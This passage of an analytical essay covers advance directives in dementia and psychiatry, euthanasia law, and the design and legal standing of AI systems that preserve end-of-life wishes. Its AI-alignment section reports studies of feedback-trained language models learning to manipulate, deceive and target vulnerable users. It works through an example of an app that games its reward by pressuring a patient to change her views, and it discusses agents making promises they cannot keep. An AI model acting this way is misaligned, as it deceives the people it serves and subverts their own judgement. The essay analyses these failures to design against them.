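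Dresser and Dworkin disagree less when the treatment is unpleasant. If Margo needed dialysis three times a week and fought the nurses every time, Dresser could support stopping it for her present comfort, and Dworkin could support stopping it because she had refused it in advance. The antibiotics are a harder case because they would hardly bother her and would return her to a life she enjoys. Doctors who treat her can reconsider when she next falls ill, but she may meanwhile live for years in a condition she dreaded.

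### Binding yourself when you expect to recover

Some people write a directive because they expect to object to it later. These are called self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he told the crew to ignore him if he begged to be untied. In psychiatry, these directives are mainly for people whose illness comes and goes, such as people with bipolar disorder.

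A hypothetical patient, Nadia, has had three manic episodes. Each time, she stopped sleeping, gave away money and insisted that she had never felt better. While she is well, she and her psychiatrist write a directive that records the early signs of an episode, the hospital and medicines she accepts, and her instruction to treat her even if she refuses. It takes effect when those signs appear and she can no longer make the decision herself. A doctor could then treat her before she loses her savings, whereas ordinary rules on compulsory treatment often require doctors to wait until there is serious danger.

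The Netherlands has recognised self-binding directives in law since 2008, and its Compulsory Mental Health Care Act has governed them since 2020. The patient draws up the directive with a clinician while she has capacity. It must set out when compulsory care should begin and end, and which care she accepts. If she later resists, a court must authorise the treatment.

Many people who might use these directives support the idea of them. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed written answers from 565 people in the UK who said they had bipolar disorder. Of these, 82% supported the idea, and 89% of those supporters explained that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. The respondents chose to take part in an online survey and were asked only about the idea, so the 82% figure doesn't show how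 many people would sign a directive or still approve of it after a forced admission. But unlike Margo when she signed hers, they knew from experience what it is like to be ill.

Nadia will also probably recover. She can then tell her psychiatrist whether he was right to step in or mistook a good mood for mania, and they can change the directive after each episode if it didn't work well. Margo's directive may take effect only once, and she will never be able to judge the result.

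Dworkin used temporary illness to defend precedent autonomy. He imagined a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. If the dying man loses his nerve and pleads for blood while still competent, doctors should give it to him, because he has changed his mind. But if the accident that made him need blood has also left him temporarily deranged, and he pleads for it in that state, Dworkin thought that a transfusion would violate his autonomy.

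Dworkin argued that the deranged man's earlier refusal stands because he cannot make a fresh decision, not because he will be appalled when he recovers. The competent man might be equally appalled the next day, Dworkin noted, yet doctors should still do what he asks. If Dworkin is right, a patient with permanent dementia is in the same position as the deranged man, and her earlier decision also stands.

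The comparison isn't entirely convincing. The deranged man's faith is still his in an ordinary sense, much as a sleeping person still has her beliefs, and he will act on it again when he recovers, but Margo's horror of dementia may be gone for good. *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respect for autonomy requires honouring only the desires that still belong to the patient. On that view, Nadia's directive could still have authority if her settled wishes survive an episode of mania, but Margo's would lose much of its authority.

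Dresser's reasoning also supports treating Nadia, because Nadia will have to live with the debts. So people on both sides of the dispute about Margo could accept many psychiatric self-binding directives. Designers of AI systems should be careful about treating that acceptance as support for binding directives in dementia.

### Euthanasia on an earlier request

Some people with dementia have asked in advance for a doctor to end their lives, which goes further than refusing antibiotics and letting an illness take its course. A Dutch case shows how hard it can be to apply such a request. In 2012, a woman with Alzheimer's disease wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband, and that she did not want to go into an institution for people with dementia. She revised the document in 2015, writing that she wanted euthanasia when she herself thought the time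 was right.

By 2016 she was 74 and living in a nursing home. She sometimes said she wanted to die, and at other times said things were not yet bad enough. A doctor concluded that she was suffering unbearably and no longer understood what euthanasia meant. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman tried to get up while the doctor was giving her the lethal drugs, but her family held her still and the doctor continued.

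Prosecutors charged the doctor, in the first such case since the Dutch euthanasia law took effect in 2002. A court in The Hague cleared her in 2019, and the Supreme Court confirmed in April 2020 that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient with advanced dementia who can no longer express her will. The request must cover that situation, and the patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. A doctor may interpret the request in light of what else is known about the patient's intentions and need not follow its literal wording. The doctor may also first sedate a patient who is likely to become agitated.

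The ruling gives considerable weight to earlier wishes, but less than Dworkin's argument would. It would not have allowed euthanasia for Margo, because she was happy. The court also accepted that a patient's words or behaviour can show that her condition is not the one she had in mind when she wrote the request. Doctors can also refuse to carry out euthanasia.

The power to interpret the woman's request mattered most in this case. Taken literally, the phrase about the time being right required a judgement she could no longer make. Someone could conclude that her request had lapsed, or that she had trusted others to recognise the time for her. An AI system could have found the wording within seconds and argued fluently for either conclusion. It would have been far more useful in 2015, when it could have asked her what should happen if she no longer understood the question.

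Since 30 October 2024, Quebec has allowed a person diagnosed with a serious and incurable illness that will take away her capacity to make an advance request for medical aid in dying. She writes it with a clinician's help while she still has capacity, and describes the symptoms that should lead to a decision. She can also name trusted people who will tell clinicians when they think the time has come. Clinicians must then confirm that she has reached the condition she described and that she is suffering unbearably. Because she must have a diagnosis before making the request, she has some idea of what she faces, unlike a healthy 50-year-old who dreads dementia.

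Under the Quebec law, clinicians must also respect a patient's refusal at the time of the procedure, even if she no longer has capacity. This is close to Shiffrin's view that the ability to exercise one's will is enough. The advance request is therefore the reverse of a self-binding directive, because a later refusal overrides it. Clinicians still have to distinguish a refusal of death from the resistance that some people with dementia show to being washed or touched. When the law took effect, Canada's Criminal Code still did not allow advance requests, so Quebec instructed its prosecutors not to charge clinicians who followed the provincial rules.

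### When the earlier wish was to be kept alive

Philosophers have concentrated on patients who refused treatment and later seemed content. They have given less attention to the patient who asks in advance for doctors to keep her alive, but whose life with dementia other people decide isn't worth prolonging. In October 2026, Lauren Hersch Nicholas and her colleagues published a survey experiment suggesting that this patient may have more reason to worry.

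The researchers recruited 5,965 US adults. Of these, 2,004 were caring for another adult (HealthDay, 2026). Each respondent considered two invented patients, one with dementia and one without. Both patients were 85, had depended on others for daily care, and were unconscious in hospital with a sudden, severe illness (Psychiatric News, *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients*, 2026). The researchers randomly varied other details, including the patient's sex, the surrogate's relationship to the patient, the treatment and the contents of any directive. Respondents then recommended what the surrogate should choose.

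| Patient's directive | Recommended life-sustaining treatment: dementia | Recommended life-sustaining treatment: no dementia | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 38.9% | 23.3 |
| Requested life-sustaining treatment | 41.0% | 66.3% | 25.3 |
| Requested comfort care only | 7.6% | 14.4% | 6.8 |

The university's news release, Pieters's *Study Finds Dementia Influences Decisions About Life-Sustaining Treatment, Even When Advance Directives Request It* (2026), puts the effect of dementia at about 19 percentage points, close to the average of the three gaps. For patients who had asked for treatment, the gap was 25.3 points.

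A directive requesting life-sustaining treatment raised respondents' support for it by 25.4 points for patients with dementia and 27.4 points for those without. But dementia lowered support by nearly as much, so respondents were about as likely to recommend treatment for a patient with dementia who had requested it in writing as for a patient without dementia who had left no directive.

Respondents also departed from requests for treatment far more often than from requests for comfort care. They recommended life-sustaining treatment 7.6% of the time when a patient with dementia had requested comfort care only, and failed to recommend it 59% of the time when such a patient had requested it. If surrogates behave in the same way, Margo's refusal would probably be followed even without Dworkin's argument, while a woman who had asked to be kept alive would need a determined advocate.

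Dresser's argument doesn't easily justify this pattern. The patients were unconscious, so none was objecting to treatment or showing distress. Respondents may have wanted to spare them further suffering, or may have assumed that nobody with dementia can have a good life, the stereotype Dresser criticises. Respondents who wanted life-sustaining treatment for themselves were also more likely to recommend it for the patient, which suggests that some respondents were consulting their own values.

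They did have to guess at facts that a real surrogate would ask about, because the descriptions left out the patient's chance of survival, the severity of her dementia and her quality of life before admission. Someone who pictured the last stage of Alzheimer's disease might reasonably doubt that she had meant her request to cover it. Still, the result fits Nicholas's earlier experiment, which NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* also summarises.

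A predictor that learned from surrogates' past decisions could reproduce this bias and present it as the patient's own preference. A system that stored her request could at least show it to the surrogate, but most of these respondents did not recommend treatment for the patient with dementia even after being told what the directive requested. Her reasons might persuade more people than the request alone, especially if she had written that she expected to lose her memory and wanted to go on living anyway.

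## Designing a system that keeps a person's commitments

If a woman's wishes conflict, the system's designer has to decide which one a doctor sees first. The obvious options are the first wish she recorded, the latest one she recorded while she had capacity, the one she expresses now, and the one the system infers she would have now if she could still decide.

A hypothetical patient, Irene, shows how much the rule matters. At 61, soon after her brother died in intensive care, she recorded that she never wanted a ventilator. At 68 she had lung disease and caught pneumonia. She agreed to a ventilator, spent nine days on it and went home. She then recorded that she would accept one again for up to two weeks if doctors expected her to get home. Her doctor had told her that people with lungs like hers rarely recover if they need one for longer.

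Irene, now 74, has dementia and another bout of pneumonia. Doctors expect her to get home if they ventilate her, but she can't weigh the decision. When a doctor describes the breathing tube, she shakes her head and says, "No, leave me be." The system also holds two years of notes from her care home, which describe a cheerful woman who loves visits from her great-nephew. It infers from them that she would want every chance to live.

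| Wish the system presents | When she arrives | On day 15, if she is on a ventilator and slowly improving |
|---|---|---|
| First recorded | Refuse the ventilator | Stop |
| Latest recorded with capacity | Accept it for up to two weeks | Stop |
| Expressed now | Refuse it | No answer, because she is sedated |
| Inferred current wish | Probably accept it | Probably continue |

Presenting Irene's first wish is hard to defend, because she changed her mind at 68, when she was fully able to. But a system can do this by accident if the hospital has only the old form, or if a model fine-tuned on decades of her writing repeats the view she expressed most often.

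Presenting what Irene expresses now takes her distress seriously, but her answer could change within the hour. An inferred wish is always available, even on questions nobody ever asked her, so a busy hospital would be tempted to use it. An agent designed to keep refining its picture of its user would also naturally offer one. But an inference about ventilators might rest on a nurse's note that Irene is cheerful, which doesn't record her view of them.

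The last wish she recorded while she had capacity is the best starting point, because she understood the question when she answered it. Doctors should still know that she is objecting now, and the two-week limit might no longer make medical sense.

### When earlier and later selves disagree

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, face a more general version of this choice. Their methods usually assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its opening example, a user with health problems tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food.

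They describe such cases with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), a model in which a system acts step by step and its actions can change both the world and the person. It has these parts:

- $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$.
- $\theta_t$ is the person's "cognitive state" at that step, meaning everything that affects her judgements, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- $a_t$ is the system's action.
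- $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$ is the probability of each possible next situation and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the action.
- $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is the score that the person would give that step if she were in state $\theta$.

In an ordinary Markov decision process there is only one scoring function, so the best plan is the one with the highest total. In a DR-MDP the same step can get different scores from the same person at different times, so the designer has to choose whose scores to add up. Over $H$ steps, three of the options are:

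$$U_{\text{initial}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{real-time}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

$$U_{\text{final}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The initial objective uses the scores the person gives at the start, the real-time objective uses her scores at each moment, and the final objective uses the scores she would give at the end, looking back.

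Suppose that Irene, at 68, has two sessions with a planning app. In each session the app can either wait, recording what she says, or press her to refuse ventilators. If it presses, she agrees by the end of the session and stays persuaded. If it waits, her view doesn't change. Before any persuasion, Irene scores waiting at 2 and pressing at −3. Once persuaded, she scores waiting at 1 and pressing at 8, because she enjoys hearing her new view confirmed.

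| App's plan | Initial | Real-time | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then wait | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait, then press | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| Press, then wait | −1 | −2 | 9 |
| Press, then press | −6 | 5 | 16 |

The earlier Irene would choose waiting twice, and the persuaded Irene would choose pressing twice. No plan is best by both sets of scores, a situation Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. More data about Irene would not remove the ambiguity, because the app in the example already has exact information about how she would judge everything.

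The first-recorded rule resembles the initial objective, and presenting what Irene expresses now resembles the real-time one. Choosing the latest wish she recorded while she had capacity resembles what Carroll and colleagues call a privileged reward, in which the designer decides that one of her states has authority. The inferred wish fits least well because it depends on what she would want at 74 if she still had capacity. She may never be in that state, and the model covers only states that a person can reach.

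### Satisfying a rule by changing the person

The real-time objective favours pressing Irene twice, even though it looks respectful because it counts her own view at every moment. The app loses 3 points in the first session, while she still objects, and gains 8 in the second, after she has changed. If developers train the app to maximise her satisfaction, it can learn to persuade her without being programmed to, because she is easier to satisfy once she has changed.

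Carroll and colleagues make the same point with the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and each later one at 100, so over three or more steps the best real-time plan is to expose him at every step.

Judging everything by the person's initial view prevents this in the first example but causes a different problem. If Irene had first used the app during a depression that had already led her to refuse, her initial scores would give 16 points for pressing twice and only 2 for waiting twice. The app would be rewarded for keeping her in that state, even as she recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Regular retraining may not help, because someone who has been held to a view may express it again.

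Experiments provide some evidence that training can produce this behaviour. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. A frightened patient could easily belong to such a minority, and testing on typical users would not reveal the problem. Developers of a planning system should therefore not train it to maximise approval or agreement, including the kind of agreement rate reported for ACPAgent.

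A model can also shift someone's priorities without any incentive to do so. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. The others read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. Right after the conversations, those who had talked with a model gave personal interests 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations more weight, relative to social ones, than the readers did. By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

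These participants were advising strangers, not planning their own care, but the result is a good reason not to treat a wish as settled at the end of a chat. Asking people whether the AI influenced them probably wouldn't help, since their opinions of the model did not predict who shifted. Waiting also has limits, since Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five minutes with a chatbot that did have instructions to change people's moral judgements had an effect for two weeks.

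### How much influence to allow

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. Their most cautious proposal, ParetoUD, allows only plans that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having the system do nothing. From those, it picks a plan for which any alternative that is better for one version is worse for another. In Irene's example, if waiting counts as doing nothing, the only plan left is to wait twice.

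Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this rule would often recommend inaction. They regard influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they would limit it instead. One of their limits, reflective endorsement, rules out any course of events that the person would reject looking back from her final state. This doesn't protect Irene, because once persuaded, she gives pressing twice 16 points and would warmly endorse it. A patient who dies without regaining capacity may also have no meaningful final view to consult. Kanwal and Tran would limit manipulation too, and most of the protection would have to come from that limit.

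Their objection to inaction is strong for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which people use in order to change, but weaker for a system whose main purpose is to preserve what someone has said. Even that system should correct mistakes, such as an overestimate of the chance of surviving CPR.

These scores could come from either correction or manipulation. If "press" meant "explain what CPR involves", they could describe a woman who disliked a lesson at first and was later grateful for it. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story in this way can make the same influence look desirable. A designer therefore needs a standard from outside the model. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, offers a helpful one. Its criteria for distorted values exclude cases where the AI helps someone express a value she already held, and cases where her view changes because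 she learned she had a fact wrong.

### Recording a wish so that others can use it later

Nobody seems to have published a complete design for a system that keeps end-of-life commitments, but several sources supply parts of one. Sim and colleagues recommend that agents admit what they cannot know and log major changes, and that designers specify which inputs can update an agent and who may supply them. Morris and Brubaker (2024) offer other ideas in *Generative Ghosts*, their study of AI agents that represent people who have died and can produce new statements in character. Combining these ideas into one procedure is a new proposal, as is any later step without a named source.

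The system should first ask Irene for her answer in her own words, before it offers any argument, as ACPAgent did. It should then ask for her reasons and the conditions in which the answer applies. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that researchers should not treat preferences as basic. Irene's "two weeks," for example, came from a medical fact that could change. One Singapore participant pointed out that new drugs might appear within six months. He also said that he would no longer care about staying alive at 88, a condition that a system could record.

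A few weeks later, the system should ask her the question again, without discussing it first or showing her earlier answer. If the two answers match, it marks the wish as confirmed. If they don't, it shows her both and asks what changed. She might lose capacity before she is asked again, so an unconfirmed wish should still count, but the doctor should be able to see that it is unconfirmed.

The record should also state its provenance, which Morris and Brubaker define as who created or authorised the agent. A system that Irene trained herself has a better claim to represent her than one her niece built from old emails after the dementia began. Morris and Brubaker also warn that several agents may represent the same person. If two hospitals each hold a version of Irene's wishes, doctors need to know which version replaced the other.

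### Deciding who may revise it

Irene should say which parts of the record each person can change. She might let her niece add facts, such as a new diagnosis, and let doctors update the medical information, but let nobody except herself change her wishes. If someone finds new evidence after she has lost capacity, such as an old letter, the system could keep it as a late addition with the finder's name, without changing the wish she confirmed.

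While the person has capacity, she must be able to cancel a wish at once by telling the system or a nurse. A replacement wish can wait until the second session. If she cancels a refusal and never confirms a new one, doctors go back to their usual practice and treat her.

Cancelling after Irene has lost capacity is much harder to design for. Software that helps people limit their own phone use has a milder version of this problem. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes such tools as enforcing a person's present wishes on their future self, and calls finding the right level of strictness a universal challenge. A limit that is too easy to override may not work as a commitment. But a person who regrets a strict phone limit loses an evening at most, while Irene could die or spend weeks receiving treatment that frightens her.

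The best the system can do is ask her in advance how to treat a later "no". Where the law allows a choice, she could decide that it should cancel her acceptance of a ventilator, make doctors pause and consult her niece, or have no effect. Pausing seems the safest default, though in an emergency there may be only minutes for it. She might also choose differently for different treatments, because a self-binding directive for mania and a refusal of antibiotics in dementia raise different problems.

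### Scheduling reviews that really happen

Irene's system should ask her to review her wishes after events that could change them, such as a new diagnosis, a hospital stay or the death of someone close. A yearly reminder is a useful backup, but the review by Murali and colleagues suggests that changes in health and mood matter more than the passage of time. NUS Medicine says its planned system will point out tensions and inconsistencies in what a person tells it. That would be useful when Irene reviews her wishes, because she can still explain them.

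A language model may promise a review that it can't carry out. *Empty Commitments* (2026) studies such promises. An agent makes one if it tells someone "I'll remind you tomorrow" but won't be running then and has no scheduling tool to start it. It also makes one if it promises that a colleague will call back but has no way to delegate the task. Irene's system could make either mistake by promising to ask her again next spring or assuring her that her doctor will read the new version.

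Reviews therefore need an ordinary calendar program and a named person who gets an alert if a review is missed. Developers should also check the details of each reminder, because the test in *Empty Commitments* checks only whether the agent used a suitable tool and would pass an agent that set the reminder for the wrong year. If Irene misses a review, her wish should stay in force with its date clearly visible, because cancelling it automatically would punish people for being ill or forgetful.

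### When the system stops learning

Morris and Brubaker use "cutoff date" for the choice between an agent that stays static after the person's death and one that keeps evolving. They also distinguish agents first deployed after the death from those that start as "generative clones" working for the living person and change roles when she dies.

In care planning, the cut-off needs to come before death, because Irene can no longer correct the system once she loses capacity. It also needs to be reversible, because capacity can return, for example when an infection clears. The system should stop updating its record of her wishes about ventilators when a clinician records that she can't make that decision, and start again if a clinician records that she can. Capacity depends on the decision, so the system could meanwhile keep learning her wishes about simpler matters.

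The system could keep Irene's wishes fixed while it continues to learn about treatments for pneumonia. Morris and Brubaker note that an agent's knowledge of the wider world can be static or evolve separately from what it holds about the person. The system could also store what nurses see of her now, in a separate section with dates, for doctors who give weight to her present interests.

Irene should also decide what happens to her agent after her death. Morris and Brubaker want creators to decide when such an agent ends and what happens to its data. Irene trained hers to speak about ventilators. Without instructions from her, her relatives could also consult it about her will or talk to it because they miss her, even though she may not have agreed to either use.

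### What the doctor sees

The doctor should see Irene's words before any interpretation of them. Morris and Brubaker describe a simple model for this, Fredbot, a chatbot that the futurist Ray Kurzweil made to preserve the memory of his father, Fred. It answers questions only with exact quotations from what Fred left behind. A generative ghost, by contrast, can comment on events after the person's death. Any inference Irene's system offers should appear separately, with the passages it is based on and a warning that she never said it.

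The system's wording also matters. Morris and Brubaker distinguish agents that present themselves as the person from those that present themselves as a representation of them. "I want to go home" in Irene's voice could move a family deeply even if a model had made it up. "Irene wrote this in May, aged 68" is less moving but much easier to check.

When Irene arrives with pneumonia, the doctor would see that her latest confirmed wish is to accept a ventilator for up to two weeks, and that this replaced an earlier refusal. If Irene had asked for a pause, the doctor would also see that her "no" calls for a conversation with her niece before anyone inserts the tube.

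On day 15, the limit has passed and the doctor would see Irene's reason for it. If people with lungs like hers still rarely recover after two weeks, her limit applies as she meant it. If a new drug has changed that, her reason no longer holds, but she never said what she would want in that case. The system should report that gap and leave the decision to her surrogate and doctors. It should do the same for a treatment she had never heard of, such as a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

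The log should show every change to the record, who made it and why. Sim and colleagues ask for this only for major changes, but a small edit can matter a great deal, such as changing "two weeks" to "a few weeks". The log should also keep any conversation with the AI just before a change. A reviewer could then check whether Irene had learned a fact, found words for something she already believed, or adopted a view that the model suggested. Morris and Brubaker also propose a secure override that can disable an agent if hackers take control of it. If someone uses the override, doctors should still be able to read the last version of the record that Irene confirmed.

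### The costs of freezing and of learning

Freezing Irene's wishes has a drawback even if the medical information stays current, because a new drug might have changed what she wanted and nobody can ask her. By October 2025, nobody had successfully brought a preference predictor into clinical practice, which *Patient preference predictors revisited* attributes to a similar neglect of setting and timing. Recorded reasons and conditions make a frozen wish less crude, but they can't cover everything.

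Continual learning has the opposite problem, because small errors can build up. Suppose a system updates its picture of Irene every month, and each update has a 1% chance of introducing an unnoticed mistake. After ten years, the chance of at least one such mistake is $1 - 0.99^{120}$, or about 70%. An agent that is always learning can also fall behind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants aim for the preferences they have currently inferred, and so fail to account for changes in the user or society.

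While Irene has capacity, letting the system keep learning is less risky than freezing its record, because she can read the record and correct it. Once she loses capacity, she can't correct it, and a mistaken update could decide whether she lives. A frozen record can also be wrong, but the doctor can use its date and reasons to see where it might be out of date. If Irene knows when the system will stop changing, it could change with her until then, like the "buddy" that one Singapore participant imagined, and still offer the stability of a legal document.

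The procedure is also a lot of work for people, most of whom never fill in even a simple form. Irene would have to explain her reasons, answer the questions twice, decide how her later objections should be treated, and return for a review after every serious illness. A dated page stating her reasons might provide much of the benefit without any AI. Software would still help by presenting the questions, scheduling the reviews and retrieving the page at any hour. A sensible trial would compare the full system with the page alone and count how many people complete each.

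## Who may hold legal authority and who answers for errors

Irene's dated page could have legal force without AI. Under the main US model law, doctors generally must follow a wish that a patient expressed while she understood what it meant. An AI agent that decided for her would have no legal authority, because that law, like the statutes of England and Singapore, allows only humans to act as health care proxies.

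### Who may be a proxy

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)* is a model law that takes effect only in states that enact it. Delaware's legislature passed its version, *SB309* (2024), in June 2024, and Utah's version, in the Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, took effect on 1 January 2026. The model Act defines a proxy, or "agent", as an individual whom the person appoints. That individual must be an adult or an emancipated minor, which excludes a chatbot. Utah also requires an individual, and Nebraska requires a "natural person", according to the definitions on Counsel Stack.

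In their comments, the drafters treat the definition as a rule about age, so they were probably not thinking of chatbots. But the Uniform Act has a broader term, "person", which covers companies, governments and other legal entities, and the drafters did not use it for proxies. A company therefore can't be a proxy, and an AI system couldn't be one even if a state gave it the legal personhood that companies have.

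Similarly, under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a trust corporation (a company that manages property for others) may manage someone's money under a lasting power of attorney, but only an individual aged 18 or over may make decisions about that person's health. Singapore's Mental Capacity Act 2008 also reserves personal welfare decisions for individuals, who must be at least 21.

An AI proxy would face another obstacle in Singapore. Sim and colleagues note that doctors there need not follow a care plan or even a human proxy when deciding about resuscitation. The workshop participants who wanted their agent to be a legal proxy were therefore asking for a power that Singapore does not give even to human proxies. The separate Advance Medical Directive Act does let people refuse extraordinary life-sustaining treatment in advance, in case they become terminally ill. They have to sign a form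 before two witnesses, one of them a doctor, so telling an AI advocate would not be enough.

### Bills that would deny AI personhood

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare that AI systems are not persons and bar them from marrying, running companies and owning property. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, said it would also help stop AI systems from holding power of attorney or making medical decisions for people, according to Futurism's *Wedding Rift*, but the bill's text does not mention powers of attorney or health care proxies.

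Spouses often decide for patients who have appointed nobody, so the ban on AI marriage would close one unlikely route to legal authority. But an AI spouse would already be ineligible where the law requires a surrogate to be an "individual".

The bill's liability rules could matter more. They would make whoever owned or used an AI system responsible for any harm it caused. According to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025), developers and manufacturers could be liable if a defect in the design, construction or instructions caused the harm. Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" would not excuse anyone from liability.

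It is unclear who the user would be when a patient is unconscious. It might be the hospital that installed the system, or the daughter who asked it about her mother. If it were the daughter, the bill would fit poorly with the usual practice of protecting surrogates who act in good faith.

Route Fifty's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025) describes a dispute over the bill. TechNet opposed it, arguing that product liability law already covers defective design. The Alliance for Secure AI replied that the bill would stop companies from avoiding responsibility by blaming their "AI agent".

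The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three committee hearings on the bill in October and November 2025. Claggett also chairs the committee, and in late 2026 he said that none of its eight AI bills was ready for a vote. Lawmakers have until mid-December to act, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*.

Other states have gone further. Idaho, Utah and North Dakota have passed measures against recognising AI as a legal person, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood*. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed a law in April 2026 that excludes AI from legal personhood. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, according to LexBlog. Such laws could settle any argument about the meaning of "natural person" in a proxy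 statute, but otherwise they change little, because AI systems were already ineligible to act as proxies.

### What legal effect an AI output could have

An AI system could influence a decision without being a proxy. A court or hospital might treat its output as evidence of the patient's wishes, as advice that her surrogate must consider, or as a binding decision.

| Legal effect | Position under the Uniform Act | Who would probably answer for a mistake |
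|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Allowed, because surrogates must follow wishes they know or can reasonably find out | The developer for a defect, or the hospital for careless use |
| Advice the surrogate must consider | Possible if the patient asked for it in advance | The surrogate who decided, though good faith usually protects her from liability |
| Binding decision | Not allowed | The clinician and hospital that acted on it |

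The right-hand column is inferred from general rules. Refolo and colleagues reviewed 16 publications on AI preference predictors to prepare for medico-legal work, but they catalogued ethical arguments and left the legal implications to a later study. Half of the publications were commentaries, so even the ethical debate consists largely of short replies.

#### Evidence of the patient's wishes

Under the Uniform Act, a "health-care instruction" is any direction in which a person states her goals or wishes about treatment. She can give it aloud or in writing and needs no witness. What Irene told an AI advocate could therefore count as an instruction, but a P4's prediction could not, because it isn't a direction she gave. This is close to the distinction Funer and Hempeler draw between a choice and evidence of a preference. The prediction might still help her niece work out what Irene would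 have wanted.

This informality is risky because a new instruction cancels an earlier one wherever they conflict. A remark Irene typed to a chatbot during a bad week could override a directive she had signed. The remark would be valid only if she understood the main risks and benefits of her choice, and a careless remark may not meet that standard. But a doctor reading the transcript years later might find it hard to tell whether she had understood them. Asking Irene the same question again a few weeks later would make the record more reliable and legally stronger.

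Evidence could also decide a family dispute. When surrogates of equal rank disagree, the Act generally requires clinicians to follow the majority. If Ruth's son and daughter disagreed, they would be tied, and the state's other laws on incapacitated patients would apply. An AI system could not cast the deciding vote. However, clinicians count only surrogates they reasonably believe are following their duties, which include respecting the patient's known wishes. If a search of Ruth's messages showed that she had clearly refused ventilation and her son dismissed this, her doctor might have grounds to disregard his vote.

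Suppose instead that the software misquoted Ruth and everyone believed it. The Uniform Act protects surrogates who try in good faith to carry out their duties, even if their decision was unreasonable. It also protects clinicians who follow a directive in good faith and reasonably believe it is valid, but not if they provide poor medical care. Ruth's family might therefore have a claim only against the developer, or against a hospital that had ignored known faults in the software.

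Neither US courts nor legislators have settled how far product liability law covers software. Many states considered bills on liability for harm caused by AI tools, but none had passed in 2026 as of midyear (Manatt Health, *Health AI Policy Tracker*, 2026). Ruth would not be liable for giving an ambiguous instruction, but her life would depend on how it was interpreted.

#### Advice the surrogate must consider

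A patient can leave instructions about how others should make a decision and whom they should consult. Irene could write that her niece must read the system's record before deciding and explain any departure from it. Her niece would still make the decision, and she would owe Irene loyalty and reasonable care. Accepting a prediction without reading Irene's own words would be a poor way to meet those duties, even if the niece's good faith protected her from a lawsuit.

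England has a human version of this role. If a patient lacks capacity and has nobody suitable to consult about serious medical treatment, the National Health Service (NHS) must normally appoint an independent mental capacity advocate. The advocate finds out what she can about the patient's wishes and reports them. The NHS must take her report into account but need not follow it.

This is a good model for an AI advocate, because it gives an isolated patient's wishes legal weight without giving the representative control. But the law requires a person in the role, so for now an AI system could at most help that person search the records.

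A hospital could also require surrogates to consider a prediction. Refolo and colleagues found a concern in the literature that predictors would shift power from families to clinicians. If a hospital chose the system and made relatives justify every disagreement with it, the hospital should bear more of the responsibility for the system's mistakes.

#### A binding decision

Funer and Hempeler describe a suggestion by some researchers that, if a patient has no legally authorised surrogate, an "autonomy algorithm" should have authority to decide instead of the patient's family. The Uniform Act does not allow this. It protects clinicians who follow a decision by another person whom they reasonably believe to have authority, and a doctor could hardly claim to believe that about an algorithm. If she followed its decision, she and her hospital would have acted without valid consent or refusal.

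Irene might try to get around the rule by instructing her doctors to do whatever her system chose. Taken literally, that is an instruction about how to make a decision, but a court would probably reject it because it would also make the system her proxy, which she is not allowed to do.

But if she had recorded her own refusal of ventilation beyond two weeks, doctors would generally have to comply, whether they read it on paper or in an app, because the authority comes from her.

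Even if a state let AI systems act as proxies, they could not make some decisions. A proxy's power to decide begins only when a court, or a qualified professional who has examined the patient, finds that she lacks capacity, so an AI system could not activate its own authority. If the patient objected to the finding and asked for life-sustaining treatment, a second professional's opinion would not be enough to justify withholding it. The Uniform Law Commission's drafters wanted her to have a court hearing first.

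Data protection law in the European Union is a further barrier because it generally gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions made without human involvement. Explicit consent can create an exception, but the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, which an unconscious patient cannot request.

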